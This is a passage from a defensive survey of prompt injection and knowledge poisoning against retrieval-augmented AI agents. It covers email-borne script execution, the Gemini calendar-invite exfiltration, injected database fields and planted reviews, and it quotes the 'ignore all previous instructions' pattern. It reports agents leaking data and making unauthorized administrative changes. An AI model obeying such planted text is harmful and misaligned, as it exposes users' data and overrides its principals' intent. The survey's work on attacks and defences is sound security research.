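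### One email and a malicious script

Chang and colleagues also tested whole attacks, from the user's question to the harm. They used the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company whose emails became public after it collapsed. A language model wrote ten questions the employee might ask, such as how to correct a deal that was entered wrongly. For each question, the researchers planted one email, then had an agent running on GPT-4o search the mailbox and do a task, such as summarising what it found. They ran each test five times.

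This table compares four versions of the email. In the first, the researchers placed the instruction directly in the context, as earlier tests did. In the others, the agent had to find the email by searching.

| Attacker's goal (GPT-4o) | Already in context | Question in front | Trigger in front | Trigger and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 4% | 14% | 2% | 16% |
| Put a phishing link in an email | 77% | 38% | 66% | 84% |
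| Email a phishing link to every contact | 100% | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| Run a malicious script, one agent | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Run a malicious script, several agents | 58% | 56% | 72% | 80% |

The last row is the paper's best-known result. The user asks for a summary of emails on a subject, and one agent searches the mailbox. The planted email claims that nobody can read the messages until the system runs a certain script. A coordinating agent passes the request to run it to other agents that write and execute code. The script then copies a secret key from the user's computer and sends it away. In the test, the key was a dummy and the script sent it to an address on the same machine.

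GPT-4o almost never ran the script when it worked as a single agent. Chang and colleagues suggest that dividing the work removed the warning signs, because the agent that executed the code got it from another agent and never received the email. They did not test this explanation separately. GPT-4o-mini showed a smaller difference. With the trigger, it ran the script in 26% of single-agent runs and 42% of multi-agent runs.

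The agents often rewrote the user's question before searching, sometimes cutting it to two or three words. The search still returned the emails with triggers in nearly every run, even though the researchers had built the triggers for the original questions. The rewriting may have interfered more with retrieving emails that had only the question in front, which the search returned 56% of the time in the phishing-link test.

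Retrieval alone can't explain why the success rate in the last row rose from 58% to 80%, because the text was already in the context in the first version. Chang and colleagues think that greater similarity to the question also made the agents more likely to follow the instruction. That is plausible, but the results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for the 58% figure.

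### Attempts to keep planted text out of the results

Both groups tried rewording the user's question before the search, so that a text built for the original wording might no longer match. This helped a little: for Zou and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. For Chang and colleagues, the retrieval rate fell by less than ten percentage points on most collections, though it dropped to around 44% on one about Covid-19. The attack recovered when Chang and colleagues built the trigger to match several wordings at once.

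Both also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, which is high for garbled text. The filter could not reliably separate Zou and colleagues' planted texts from clean ones, probably because they consisted of an ordinary question and a fluent passage. The texts with triggers were easier to spot, with an average perplexity of 154.1 against 46.6 for clean documents. But when Chang and colleagues repeated the malicious text within the document, its perplexity fell to 14.4. They conclude that the filter is useless against an attacker who expects it. A filter that also rejected unusually low scores might catch the repeated version, but they don't report trying one.

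Filtering out duplicates did nothing against PoisonedRAG, because its five texts were worded differently. Chang and colleagues also tried hiding random tokens in each document, but this had almost no effect because it seldom removed enough of the trigger. Hiding exactly the right tokens reduced retrieval, but a defender would not know which ones to hide.

They did not test hybrid search, which combines similarity with keyword matching, or re-ranking, in which a second model scores the retrieved chunks again. They acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. McKinsey's Lilli uses both, so we can't infer from these results how a planted instruction would fare there. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) re-examines poisoning with these later steps included, and requires the planted text to survive re-ranking as well as retrieval.

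### Adding, editing and replacing

In all of these experiments, the attacker adds texts and leaves the clean ones unchanged. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines the poisoned knowledge base as the original one plus the attacker's documents. But some API flaws let an attacker edit a document or replace a whole collection. Neither Zou and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues compare these cases, so the comparison here is an analysis that applies the ranking rule to the shop example, with more invented similarity scores.

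| What the attacker does | Similarity to beat | Similarity of the attacker's text | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a note | 0.74 | 0.78 | Refund policy, returns FAQ, attacker's note |
| Changes one figure in the refund policy | 0.66 | 0.83 | Altered policy, returns FAQ, exchange guide |
| Replaces the policy's text with an unrelated instruction | 0.66 | 0.10 | Returns FAQ, exchange guide, gift card terms |
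| Replaces the whole collection with one short page | None | 0.10 | Attacker's page |

When an attacker adds a chunk, the existing chunks still compete with it for retrieval. The new chunk has to score above sₖ, which the attacker usually doesn't know, and the model will probably read correct passages too.

Editing a chunk that is already in the top k removes a competitor. In the example, the attacker's version replaces the original refund policy, so it only has to score higher than the gift card terms, at 0.66. It does so easily if most of the old text is still there. Changing "thirty days" to "one year" barely alters what the passage is about, so it should keep its rank. This should hold even for questions the attacker never thought of, because the original already matched whatever customers ask about refunds. Zou and colleagues' attacker has to choose the questions in advance. *MIRAGE*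 (2025) claims to avoid this requirement for added documents, but an attacker who can edit a popular article gets the same benefit with no special technique.

The third row shows that this advantage is limited, because the chunk loses its place in the retrieval results if the attacker deletes the matching text. An attacker who wants to plant an instruction would therefore do better to insert it into the existing article than to overwrite the article. Even then, the model may read a contradiction, because the FAQ still gives thirty days and the attacker would have to edit that too.

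This assumes that the application computes a new embedding after the edit and deletes the old chunk. If the old embedding stays, as it could have in Lilli's database, the chunk keeps its similarity of 0.84 even though its text has changed. If the application stores the new chunk but keeps the old one, the edit works like an addition, and the altered policy would rank second at 0.83, just behind the correct one.

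Some researchers do consider edits to existing documents. *DenialRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who can insert or modify a document, and gives company wikis and shared documentation as examples. According to *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026), an attack called Topic-FlipRAG alters a few existing documents to change the opinions in a model's answers. The attack also adds wording designed to get the documents retrieved for searches on the topic, so its success doesn't show that an edited document would keep its rank without such wording.

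In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) studied assistants that retrieve code samples before writing a program. They took safe samples, changed the lines that prevented an attack, kept the rest of the code largely as it was, and added a comment claiming that the code was secure. They put 85 of these altered samples into a collection of 12,053 safe ones and asked for programs that did the same jobs as the altered samples. After re-ranking, every altered sample was among the top three results for its request. Three models then reproduced the intended weakness in 80% to 93% of cases.

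So a text can change in an important way and still rank highly, even with a re-ranker. But Gadey and colleagues added the altered samples to the collection rather than overwriting the originals. Each request also described what its altered sample did, which made retrieval easier than it would be with users' own questions.

An attacker who can replace the collection, as Open WebUI's web-import flaw allowed, leaves no other text in it to retrieve. If the attacker's page yields no more than k chunks, a plain top-k search returns all of them for every question, however poor the match. If the page is longer, the search returns only some of its chunks, but every result still comes from that page. An application could still discard the text by setting a minimum similarity, or dilute it by searching other collections at the same time.

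Once the clean chunks are gone, the model has nothing in its context to contradict the attacker. PoisonedRAG's main results approximate this, because its five planted texts pushed out almost everything else. They suggest that a model would repeat a false answer from a replaced collection most of the time. They are a poor guide to whether it would follow a planted instruction. In Chang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's response to instructions already in its context ranged from almost never running a script to always emailing every contact.

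## Gemini and the calendar invitation: planted text without an API flaw

Unlike the attackers in the Open WebUI, Lilli and Moltbook database cases, an attacker doesn't need a missing or faulty check to get text to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, because anyone can send its user a calendar invitation. In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported that instructions in an invitation had made Gemini copy a user's private meetings into a new event, which the sender could sometimes read. The attacker had permission to write the text, as with ordinary posts on Moltbook, and Google Calendar followed its own access rules at every later step.

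### From the invitation to the new event

Gemini answers questions about a user's schedule by reading the events in their calendar, including titles, times, attendees and descriptions. The person who sends an invitation writes its description. Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* describes an attack that works as follows:

1. The attacker sends the target an invitation. Its description reads like a request from the user for help with a routine chore, to be done whenever the user asks about any event.
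2. Nothing happens until the user asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they are free on Saturday. Gemini then loads the relevant events, including the attacker's.
3. Gemini follows the planted description. It summarises the user's meetings on a chosen day, including private ones, and creates an event with a harmless title and the summary as its description.
4. Gemini tells the user only that the time is free, as the planted text directed.
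5. The attacker opens the new event and reads the summary, if the calendar's sharing settings allow it.

Google already used a separate language model to look for malicious prompts, but the text got past it. According to Miggo, a user might reasonably ask for each of these actions, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording has little to flag.

The report covers all four stages, from writing to effect, in a commercial product. It gives neither a success rate nor the version of Gemini that Miggo tested. Miggo says the attack needed no direct user interaction, but the user does have to ask Gemini a question. The planted text named Saturday 19 July, which matches the 2025 calendar, so the test probably took place about six months before publication.

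Miggo and SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* both report that Google confirmed and fixed the flaw, but neither describes the fix. Google may have limited what Gemini can do after reading an invitation, or it may only have improved the filter, which would leave more room for a reworded attack.

### The calendar settings

Miggo says the attacker could see the new event in "many enterprise calendar configurations", while SiliconANGLE (2026) says "some". Neither lists which settings make the event visible, but Google's documentation helps identify them.

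The invitation must be on the calendar before Gemini can read it there. Users can set Calendar to add invitations from everyone or only from known senders. With the stricter option, a stranger's invitation still arrives by email but appears on the calendar only after the user accepts it, according to Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022). Known senders include people at the same company, the user's contacts and anyone the user has dealt with before.

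Sources disagree about which option is the default. Brown University's help page *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar* (Oliveira, 2025) says it is "From everyone". Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, says it is known senders. Google may have changed the default in between, or it may vary by account.

The attacker also needs to be able to read the new event's description. Google offers organisations several levels of calendar sharing, and only one of the three compared here would allow this. The last column is inferred from Google's descriptions, on the assumption that Gemini does not mark the new event private.

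| What the attacker may do with the user's calendar | What the attacker can already read | What the attack adds |
|---|---|---|
| See only free and busy times | No event details | No event details |
| See all information but change nothing | Every event except private ones | A summary of the private ones |
| See all information and make changes | Every event, including private ones | Nothing new |

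A colleague is more likely than an outsider to have the middle level of access. An organisation can share calendar details among its staff by default, but an outsider can see them only if the organisation permits it and the user shares the calendar. A colleague is also a known sender, so the stricter invitation setting would not have kept the invitation off the calendar. Miggo doesn't say whether its test attacker belonged to the target's organisation. An outsider might have been able to make Gemini add them as a guest to the new event, but Miggo doesn't report trying this.

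### The user's rights and a stranger's words

Gemini can read private meetings and create events because the user can. The attacker can do neither and only supplies the text. When Gemini acts on that text, it becomes a confused deputy, like the refund assistant in the earlier example.

The confused deputy problem is older than language models. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains how AI agents differ from the traditional case. A model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on everything in its context. The attacker's request arrives inside a document or email that the agent has reason to read, not as a call to the agent. Authority may also pass through several parties, such as the user, the company running the agent and other agents that do part of the work.

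Surapani and colleagues argue that prompt injection is itself a way to bypass authorization. A user who asks Gemini about Saturday authorizes it to read the events on the calendar, but not to follow instructions in them. If Gemini follows instructions in an event's description, whoever planted them has used the user's authority without permission. On this view, the possible harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do, not on how sophisticated the planted text is. Even a perfect detector of untrusted text would not determine whether the action requested in the text is authorized.

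The difficulty is that an ordinary permission check would find nothing wrong with any step of Miggo's attack:

- The attacker may send an invitation.
- The user may read their own private meetings.
- The user may add an event to their own calendar.
- A colleague who can see the calendar's details may read that event.

The ownership check missing from Open WebUI would make no difference here, because the user does own the meetings. The attack used a route that Calendar's permission checks did not cover, without evading any of them. Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, told The Hacker News that the attack was a "bypass" of Calendar's privacy controls, which is a fair description of the result, since the attacker could read details that the private setting was meant to hide.

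The argument therefore works only if authorization includes more than the user's rights. Surapani and colleagues say a check should also consider the task the user delegated and the source of the content that prompted the action. Checking the task would have been enough in Miggo's example, because answering whether Saturday is free does not require creating an event.

The attack would be harder to detect if the user had asked Gemini to find a free hour and book lunch. Creating an event would then be part of the task, and the system would have to notice that the event's description contained details of other meetings, or that the instruction to put them there came from an invitation. A model doesn't keep a reliable record of which sentence in its context led to which action. Some designs instead restrict actions by the origin of the data, as a later section explains.

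Where the application makes the check also affects what it can detect. Surapani and colleagues note that a service such as Calendar can enforce a refusal but often can identify only whose credentials came with the request. A check closer to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. In Miggo's attack, Calendar presumably received an ordinary request from the user's account to create an event.

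The argument also does not cover knowledge poisoning. If an invitation falsely says that Friday's board meeting has moved to Monday, Gemini can repeat the error while doing only what the user asked. Surapani and colleagues include poisoned retrieval in their account and cite PoisonedRAG, but limiting an agent's authority would not stop it from repeating false passages.

### Pandora: an instruction in a customer's record

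Many business databases also have fields that outsiders may fill in. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes Pandora, a test agent that the security company Trend Micro built to answer questions from a database. A model classifies the user's question and turns it into an SQL query. The database runs the query, and a model then summarises the results.

In the test scenario, a customer-service employee asks for a customer's purchase record. The record contains an instruction that someone has entered in a free-text field, such as feedback or delivery notes. The query returns the instruction with the rest of the record, and the application inserts it all into the prompt that asks the model for a summary. The model writes an email instead of the summary. The email poses as an internal security notice and contains a genuine-looking link to a malicious site, and the service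 sends it to other staff.

Authorization checks don't prevent this attack, because the customer was allowed to fill in the field and the employee was allowed to read it. Parameterised SQL doesn't prevent it either, because the text becomes dangerous only after it leaves the database, when a model reads it. The damage also depends on the service being able to send email without a person's approval.

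Park presents a worked example but gives no success rate, and current models might not behave the same way. The planted text opens with the familiar order to ignore all previous instructions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) report in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that such simple wording no longer worked reliably on the newer models they tested in April 2026.

Park also describes an attack on a system that stores feedback or comments in a vector store. The system embeds only each entry's title but gives the model both the title and the content. An attacker can therefore choose a title similar to a common question and put the instruction in the content, where it doesn't affect the ranking. This removes the main obstacle to planted instructions in the retrieval experiments.

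### An order number and no ownership check

Authorization can also be missing from an API that the model calls. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public chatbot that looked up customers' orders. The model picked out the order number from a message and passed it to a backend function, which ran a query like this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?`

The backend did not check whether the person asking had placed the order. Someone who asked for the contact details on another person's order received that customer's email address, and got street addresses by asking further questions. Order numbers had a fixed prefix followed by six digits, so there were at most a million to try, and the chatbot did not limit how quickly anyone could try them.

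This is broken object-level authorization with a model between the attacker and the API. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call the attacker's messages prompt injections, but their example is a plain request for contact information, which the chatbot answered as it would for any customer. They did not reproduce the attack, and their account relies on a Medium post from November 2025.

In Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness*, a security tester describes a similar experience with a client's public chatbot. Every attempt to make the chatbot break its rules failed, but it then offered to fetch the first hundred entries in a table, which turned out to be sensitive customer data. Training a model to resist injections would not have helped in either case, because neither attacker needed an injection.

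Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application search only among objects the current user is authorized to see. For orders, the query could be:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?`

The application must take the customer's identifier from the login session, because if the model supplied it, an attacker could ask for a different customer. Pandora had a related weakness because its prompts contained the restrictions on who could read which tables. Park got around them by giving the model invented examples that paired the attacker's name with restricted tables.

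Checking ownership limits what a planted instruction can do, even though it does not stop the instruction from reaching a model. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a product review that a shop's assistant reads. If the order API checks ownership, the assistant can look up only the current customer's orders. Without that check, the same instruction could expose every customer's orders. Broken authorization can therefore let an attacker's text into a model's context, as in Open WebUI, and increase the damage that text can do.

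### A planted review and an open administrative API

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested a similar combination on TicketOracle, a concert website they built for the test. Anyone could post a review, and the site's assistant could fetch any web address. An administrative API on the same machine required no authentication. It accepted connections only from that machine, so the assistant could reach it but outsiders couldn't.

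They planted a review telling the assistant to fetch the list of users from the administrative API and include it in its answer. An ordinary user then asked about the concert. Each of seven models had ten attempts:

| Model | Attack succeeded, basic system prompt | Attack succeeded, system prompt with permitted addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 each | 0 each |

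The second system prompt listed the addresses the assistant could fetch and instructed it to refuse all others. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that this made the attack more effective against Llama. But for this test they also edited the review to falsely claim that the list now included the administrative address, so either change could explain the increase. The ten attempts were in a single conversation, so earlier successes may have influenced later ones.

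A model that ignored the review could still be exploited through the open API. With the basic system prompt, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each made an unauthorized administrative change in all ten attempts when the attacker asked for it directly in the chat. The administrative API would have blocked the change, whether requested through the review or the chat, if it had required callers to prove their identity and permissions and the assistant had not been given those permissions.

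In the planted-review test, the private data went to the person who had asked about the concert, not to the author of the review. A real attacker would have needed another way to collect it, such as the new calendar event in Miggo's attack. An attacker who planted an instruction to delete a user's account would not need to collect any data.

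## Access checks when content is written and when it is retrieved

When someone writes text into a knowledge base, an application can check whether they are allowed to change the document. Before it passes that text to a model, it can also check whether the person asking the question is allowed to read it. The attacks on Open WebUI's documents and Moltbook's posts exploited missing write checks.

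### Checking every write path

A write endpoint should check the caller's rights to the particular object before changing it. For a help article, the update could be:

`UPDATE articles SET body = ? WHERE article_id = ? AND owner_id = ?`

As in the order lookup, the owner's identifier comes from the login session. If the caller doesn't own the article, no row matches and nothing changes. An article with several editors needs a lookup of who may edit it, but that check also belongs in the database query. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) recommends checking ownership there rather than in code that runs after the application has fetched the record.

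One request can involve several objects, and the caller needs rights to each of them. A batch upload, for example, may name ten files and a destination collection. Open WebUI's first fix for its batch endpoint checked the caller's rights to the files but not to the collection.

Access checks are easy to overlook in background jobs. When a user uploads a file, the application often queues a job, and a separate program later embeds the file using its own database account. That account can usually write to many collections, so the program can become a confused deputy, writing to a collection on behalf of a user who has no right to change it. The job should record which user requested it, and the program should check that user's rights again just before writing, because the user may have lost access while the job was waiting.

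A caller may be authorized to import a web page into a collection, but someone else controls the page's content. If the application fetches the page again every night, the page's owner can change the knowledge base at any time without an account. The application could keep the approved copy until an authorized user approves later changes, though this would be tedious for pages that change often.

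### Rules in the database and narrow credentials

When each endpoint does its own access check, a developer can forget one. According to *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), an application with n tools and m tables of customers' data has on the order of n × m places where this can happen, or about 300 for 20 tools and 15 tables. A forgotten check lets one customer's data reach another customer without producing an error. The paper is about reads, but a forgotten check on a write produces no error either.

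Its remedy is to move the check into the database. With row-level security, the application tells the database which customer it is acting for, and some databases can lock that setting for the life of the connection. Where row-level security isn't available, developers can limit the application to views, which are stored queries that return only that customer's rows. In both designs, a tool whose developer forgot the check still can't reach other customers' rows. The views take more work, because each table needs one and the team has to change a production database.

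A system should deny access unless a rule explicitly permits it. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes OGX, an open-source framework that works this way. OGX also labels each document with its owner at ingestion, and every chunk inherits the label. Open WebUI's access function, by contrast, allowed access to any collection whose name it did not recognise.

Reading and writing need separate permissions. Maheshwar's *Securing Knowledge Retrieval using SpiceDB and ReBAC* gives an example for SpiceDB, an open-source permission system, where both readers and writers of a document can read it, but only writers can change it.

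The application's own credentials should be equally narrow:

| Program | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Answers customers' questions | The collections it searches | Nothing |
| Imports refund articles | The refund collection | The refund collection |
| Saves search histories | Nothing | The search-history table |

If an attacker tricks the import program in this example, they can damage only the refund collection. According to CodeWall, Lilli's endpoint for saving searches gave access to the whole production database. Narrow credentials matter even more when a program's key bypasses row-level security, as Supabase's secret key does.

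Kenney and colleagues also recommend separate identities for reading and writing. They judged that keeping keys in a vault lowered the risk from connections with excessive rights only from 20 to 15 on their 25-point scale, because a vault does not limit what a key can do.

### How often these flaws allow changes

Kaur's study gives some idea of how often broken object-level authorization (BOLA) lets an attacker change something. It uses public reports from HackerOne, where organisations invite researchers to report flaws. Kaur took the 200 most upvoted reports tagged as IDOR or improper access control and disclosed between January 2021 and January 2026. Of these, 107 were detailed and relevant enough to classify fully, and 84 of those were BOLA.

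A language model sorted the reports into six families according to why authorization failed, and Kaur reviewed the doubtful cases. Kaur also classified 20 of the reports independently, and 17 of those classifications matched the model's.

| Family | Cases | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Action-level | 35 | Changes, deletes or triggers something on another user's object |
| Direct object reference | 31 | Supplies the identifier of another user's object and gains access |
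| Tenant isolation | 7 | Reaches objects belonging to another organisation |
| Workflow context | 5 | Exploits an object's state, for example after its owner has archived it |
| Chained disclosure | 4 | Gets an identifier from one endpoint and uses it at another |
| Object rebinding | 2 | Alters the field that records who owns an object |

Kaur also classified the cases by action. In 39 of the 84 (46.4%), the attacker could modify or delete an object or trigger an action on it, while 52.4% allowed only reading. Not all of the 39 would help someone plant text, since some involved deleting accounts or forcing ride acceptances. Kaur did not examine whether a language model read any of the affected data.

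The percentages come from popular public reports and may not hold for BOLA flaws in general. HackerOne's own programme and the US Department of Defense supplied 22 of the 84 cases. A quarter of the reports implied access to another user's object but did not demonstrate it. APIsec, a company that tests APIs, supported Kaur's research. Still, the result suggests that a team checking only for unauthorized reading could miss nearly half of these flaws.

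### Testing with two accounts

A tester needs at least two accounts to find such a flaw, because a single account can't show that one user has reached another's data. A test of a RAG application could go like this:

1. Create accounts A and B, and give each its own document and collection.
2. As A, note the identifiers and the original text.
3. As B, try to read, edit, delete and reprocess A's document, and to import material into A's collection.
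4. As A, check whether the document has changed.
5. Still as A, search the collection for any text that B sent.

The last step matters because the vector store can change while the source document stays the same. The tester should take the list of endpoints from the code or the API documentation, since Open WebUI's browser interface never used its vulnerable batch endpoint. When a request names two objects, the tester should also try combining objects with different owners, such as sending B's own file to A's collection. That test would have revealed the gap in Open WebUI's first fix.

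Kaur recommends repeating the tests with archived and deleted objects, with accounts from two organisations, and with an ordinary user acting on an administrator's objects.

Automated scanners often miss these flaws because the request is valid, it comes from a logged-in user, and the API reports success. To detect them, a scanner would need information on which values identify objects and who should have access to each one. Kaur estimates that a tool counting up and down through identifiers would find a fifth to a quarter of the flaws in the sample. A tool that examines each request in isolation would also miss attacks that use an identifier leaked by a different endpoint.

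### Permission-aware retrieval with OpenFGA

OpenFGA is an open-source permission service that stores relationships between users and documents. In an example from its RAG guide, documents belong to folders, and anyone who can view a folder can view every document in it. Anne owns the engineering folder and Beth is a viewer, so both can see all of its documents. Carl has access only to the roadmap.

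The guide describes two ways to apply these permissions:

- **Filtering after the search.** The application retrieves the best matches from the vector store and sends their identifiers to OpenFGA in a `BatchCheck` request. If the search returns three documents for Carl, the application drops two and gives the model only the roadmap.
- **Filtering before the search.** The application sends a `ListObjects` request to get the identifiers of every document that Carl can view. It passes that list to the vector store, which searches only those documents.

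OpenFGA's guide suggests filtering before the search when a user can view relatively few documents. Filtering afterwards is more common, and for this the guide recommends fetching two or three times as many candidates as the model needs. If the documents come from a system such as Google Drive, the application must also keep OpenFGA's copy of the permissions up to date. Until that copy is updated, someone who has lost access to a document can still get answers from it.

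Maheshwar demonstrates the effect with a user, Kim, and a document that gives employees 50 paid holidays a year. While Kim has permission to view the document, the model's answer is 50. After Maheshwar removes that permission, the answer is that the context doesn't give a number.

### What filtering after the search leaves out

Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave they can take, and the application wants five chunks. These similarity scores are invented:

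| Rank | Chunk | Similarity | May the employee read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personnel case notes | 0.88 | No |
| 2 | Parental leave policy | 0.86 | Yes |
| 3 | Another employee's request | 0.85 | No |
| 4 | Draft of next year's policy | 0.83 | No |
| 5 | Leave FAQ | 0.81 | Yes |
| 6 | Payroll guide | 0.78 | Yes |
| 7 | Legal advice | 0.77 | No |
| 8 | Staff handbook | 0.75 | Yes |
| 9 | Benefits overview | 0.72 | Yes |
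| 10 | Board minutes | 0.70 | No |

If the application searches first, it retrieves the chunks ranked 1 to 5 and has to discard three of them, so the model receives two chunks, the policy and the FAQ. If the application filters first, the model receives five chunks, ranked 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9.

Fetching ten candidates and then filtering them would give the same five chunks. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that an application fetching α times as many candidates as it needs falls short when more than 1 − 1/α of them are hidden. Here α is 2 and exactly half are hidden, so there are just enough.

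Two studies from 2026 measured the loss as recall, the share of the best permitted results that the search returned. Neither set of figures here includes extra candidates for Xu and colleagues' test:

| Study | Collection | Recall when filtering after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Arceo and Narsing | 100 chunks | 1.000 |
| Arceo and Narsing | 50,000 chunks | 0.002 |
| Xu and colleagues | 30% hidden at random | 0.70 |
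| Xu and colleagues | 30% hidden, clustered by subject | 0.68 |
| Xu and colleagues | 30% hidden, chosen to match the test questions | 0.38 |

Arceo and Narsing attribute the collapse to other customers' documents filling the top results. They report that recall does not fall with stores that can filter during the search. Xu and colleagues hid chunks awaiting a safety check rather than chunks a particular reader was barred from, but hidden chunks take up places in the top results either way. When they fetched four times as many candidates, recall reached 1.0 in all three cases.

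Checking permissions adds little delay. In Arceo and Narsing's test, it added about 19 milliseconds to a search, most of it spent contacting the login server, while the model took several seconds to answer.

Storage is a larger consideration. A separate index for each role searches only permitted chunks, but it stores shared chunks several times. *HoneyBee* (2025) compromises by grouping documents according to who may read them. Its queries ran up to six times faster than with row-level security, using 1.4 times the storage. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) found that searching one shared index and filtering the results afterwards is more efficient when a reader is allowed to see most of the collection.

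Filtering results after a search can also leak information. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) finds that people who could run complex queries could get around the isolation in two systems that filtered this way. The attacks were strongest when attackers could query the database directly. It is unclear whether they would work through an application that allows only a few fixed kinds of query. Separate indexes would prevent these attacks.

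*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, also favours early checks. It cites a test in which row-level security cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. A difference of about two queries is weak evidence on its own.

### Why the reader's permissions do not stop poisoned text

Arceo and Narsing define secure retrieval with two conditions. For a question q from user u, the application may use document d only if

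relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

where θ is a minimum relevance and P is the permission rule. The rule depends on the reader and the document, but not on who wrote the document's current text.

Suppose an intruder exploits a missing write check to change the refund period in a company's policy from thirty days to a year. Every employee may read the policy, so P permits access to it before and after the change. The retrieval check works as its developers intended, and the assistant gives employees the wrong period. Likewise, if someone changed the 50 holidays in Maheshwar's document to 5, Kim would still have permission to read it, so the retrieval check would let the false number through.

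*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, notes that an attacker without high privileges can plant instructions in a document with a low security classification, which many people are allowed to read. To keep those instructions out of the source, the application has to check that the writer is authorized to change the document.

Checking whether the reader may view a document still keeps documents that only the attacker can read out of everyone else's context. Like the ownership check on orders, it also limits what a planted instruction can make the model retrieve. But attackers can often share their own documents. In OpenFGA's example, anyone who managed to add a document to the engineering folder would reach both Anne and Beth, because the document would inherit the folder's viewers. The guide's retrieval checks test only who may view a document and do not check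 who was allowed to add it.

Arceo and Narsing sent 90 hostile prompts that tried to extract another customer's data. Without permission checks, 62% to 80% of the prompts retrieved some, and with the checks none did. They conclude that the defence resists prompt injection however the model behaves. This holds for leaks between customers, which is what they measured. But the attackers in the test typed the prompts themselves, so the results don't cover instructions planted in a document that the user is allowed to read.

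### Stolen credentials and permitted authors

A write check can't distinguish an employee from someone using that employee's stolen password. It also lets through a malicious edit by someone authorized to make it, or an instruction in a calendar invitation that anyone may send. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) states this limit formally for systems that accept only signed documents. An insider with a valid signing key can sign a false document, so the attack succeeds as often as it would with no defence. This result follows from the definitions and needs no experiment.

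An organisation can require a second person to approve changes to important documents, so that one stolen account isn't enough to alter them. It can also check the content, but small edits are hard to spot. When Patil changed a tax deduction by $50,000, the passage's new embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the original. This supports the earlier assumption that an article with one altered figure would keep its place in the search results, and it means that a filter that flags unusual embeddings would miss the change.

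Patil's system instead compares each figure with the same figure elsewhere in the collection. It caught all 430 altered figures in a test on US tax guidance, but each had a correct version in another passage. A company may state its refund period only once, leaving the system nothing to compare it with. Attackers who knew how the system worked could also evade it by spelling out numbers or writing them in unusual forms, which cut detection to 69.1%.

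Xu and colleagues tested a more general detector that examined new text before the application accepted it as trusted. It caught 125 of 128 poisoned items made by the method it was designed for, but only 4 of 64 made by a different method. It also rejected 65 of 320 harmless items.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how far object-level write checks reduce prompt injection. Arceo and Narsing measured leaks, and Kaur counted authorization flaws without testing their effect on models. Testing a single working check would reveal little, because it should refuse every unauthorized write it covers. A more useful study would measure how many write paths in real applications lack a check, and how much planted text arrives through those paths compared with routes open to everyone.

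*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports the closest experiment, which tested a list of approved documents in LightRAG, a system that stores chunks and also extracts descriptions of the people, things and relationships mentioned in them. The defense excluded any document whose hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, was not on the list. This kept every poisoned chunk out of the model's context, but some attacks still succeeded because the extracted descriptions reached the model.

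The same happened with a genuine amendment that was not on the list. Its wording reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases, and never through the chunks. The filter withheld chunks only after LightRAG had processed the documents. Refusing an unapproved document before indexing should keep its text out of both the descriptions and the chunks, but it would delay genuine amendments until someone approved them.

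## Marking, training and filtering: defences at the model

An access check doesn't stop people who are allowed to add text, such as the sender of a calendar invitation, from planting instructions in it. Developers therefore also try to make models less likely to obey instructions in retrieved text. They mark the text as data, train models to ignore instructions in it, or use a second model to remove the instructions first. These methods did well in their original tests, but most did badly once attackers adapted to them.

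### Marking retrieved text as data

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposed altering retrieved text so that a model can tell it from the operator's instructions. In the system prompt, the operator describes the alteration and tells the model never to obey text altered this way. The simplest version, delimiting, puts a symbol at each end of the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so a refund article might begin "Customers^may^return^goods". Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which the most capable models can read directly.

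The Microsoft researchers wrote 1,000 documents that each told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, delimiting cut the attack success rate by about half. On summarisation, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking left it at 8% when GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions about a document, the task closest to RAG, so the abstract's claim of a fall to below 2% doesn't fit every result.

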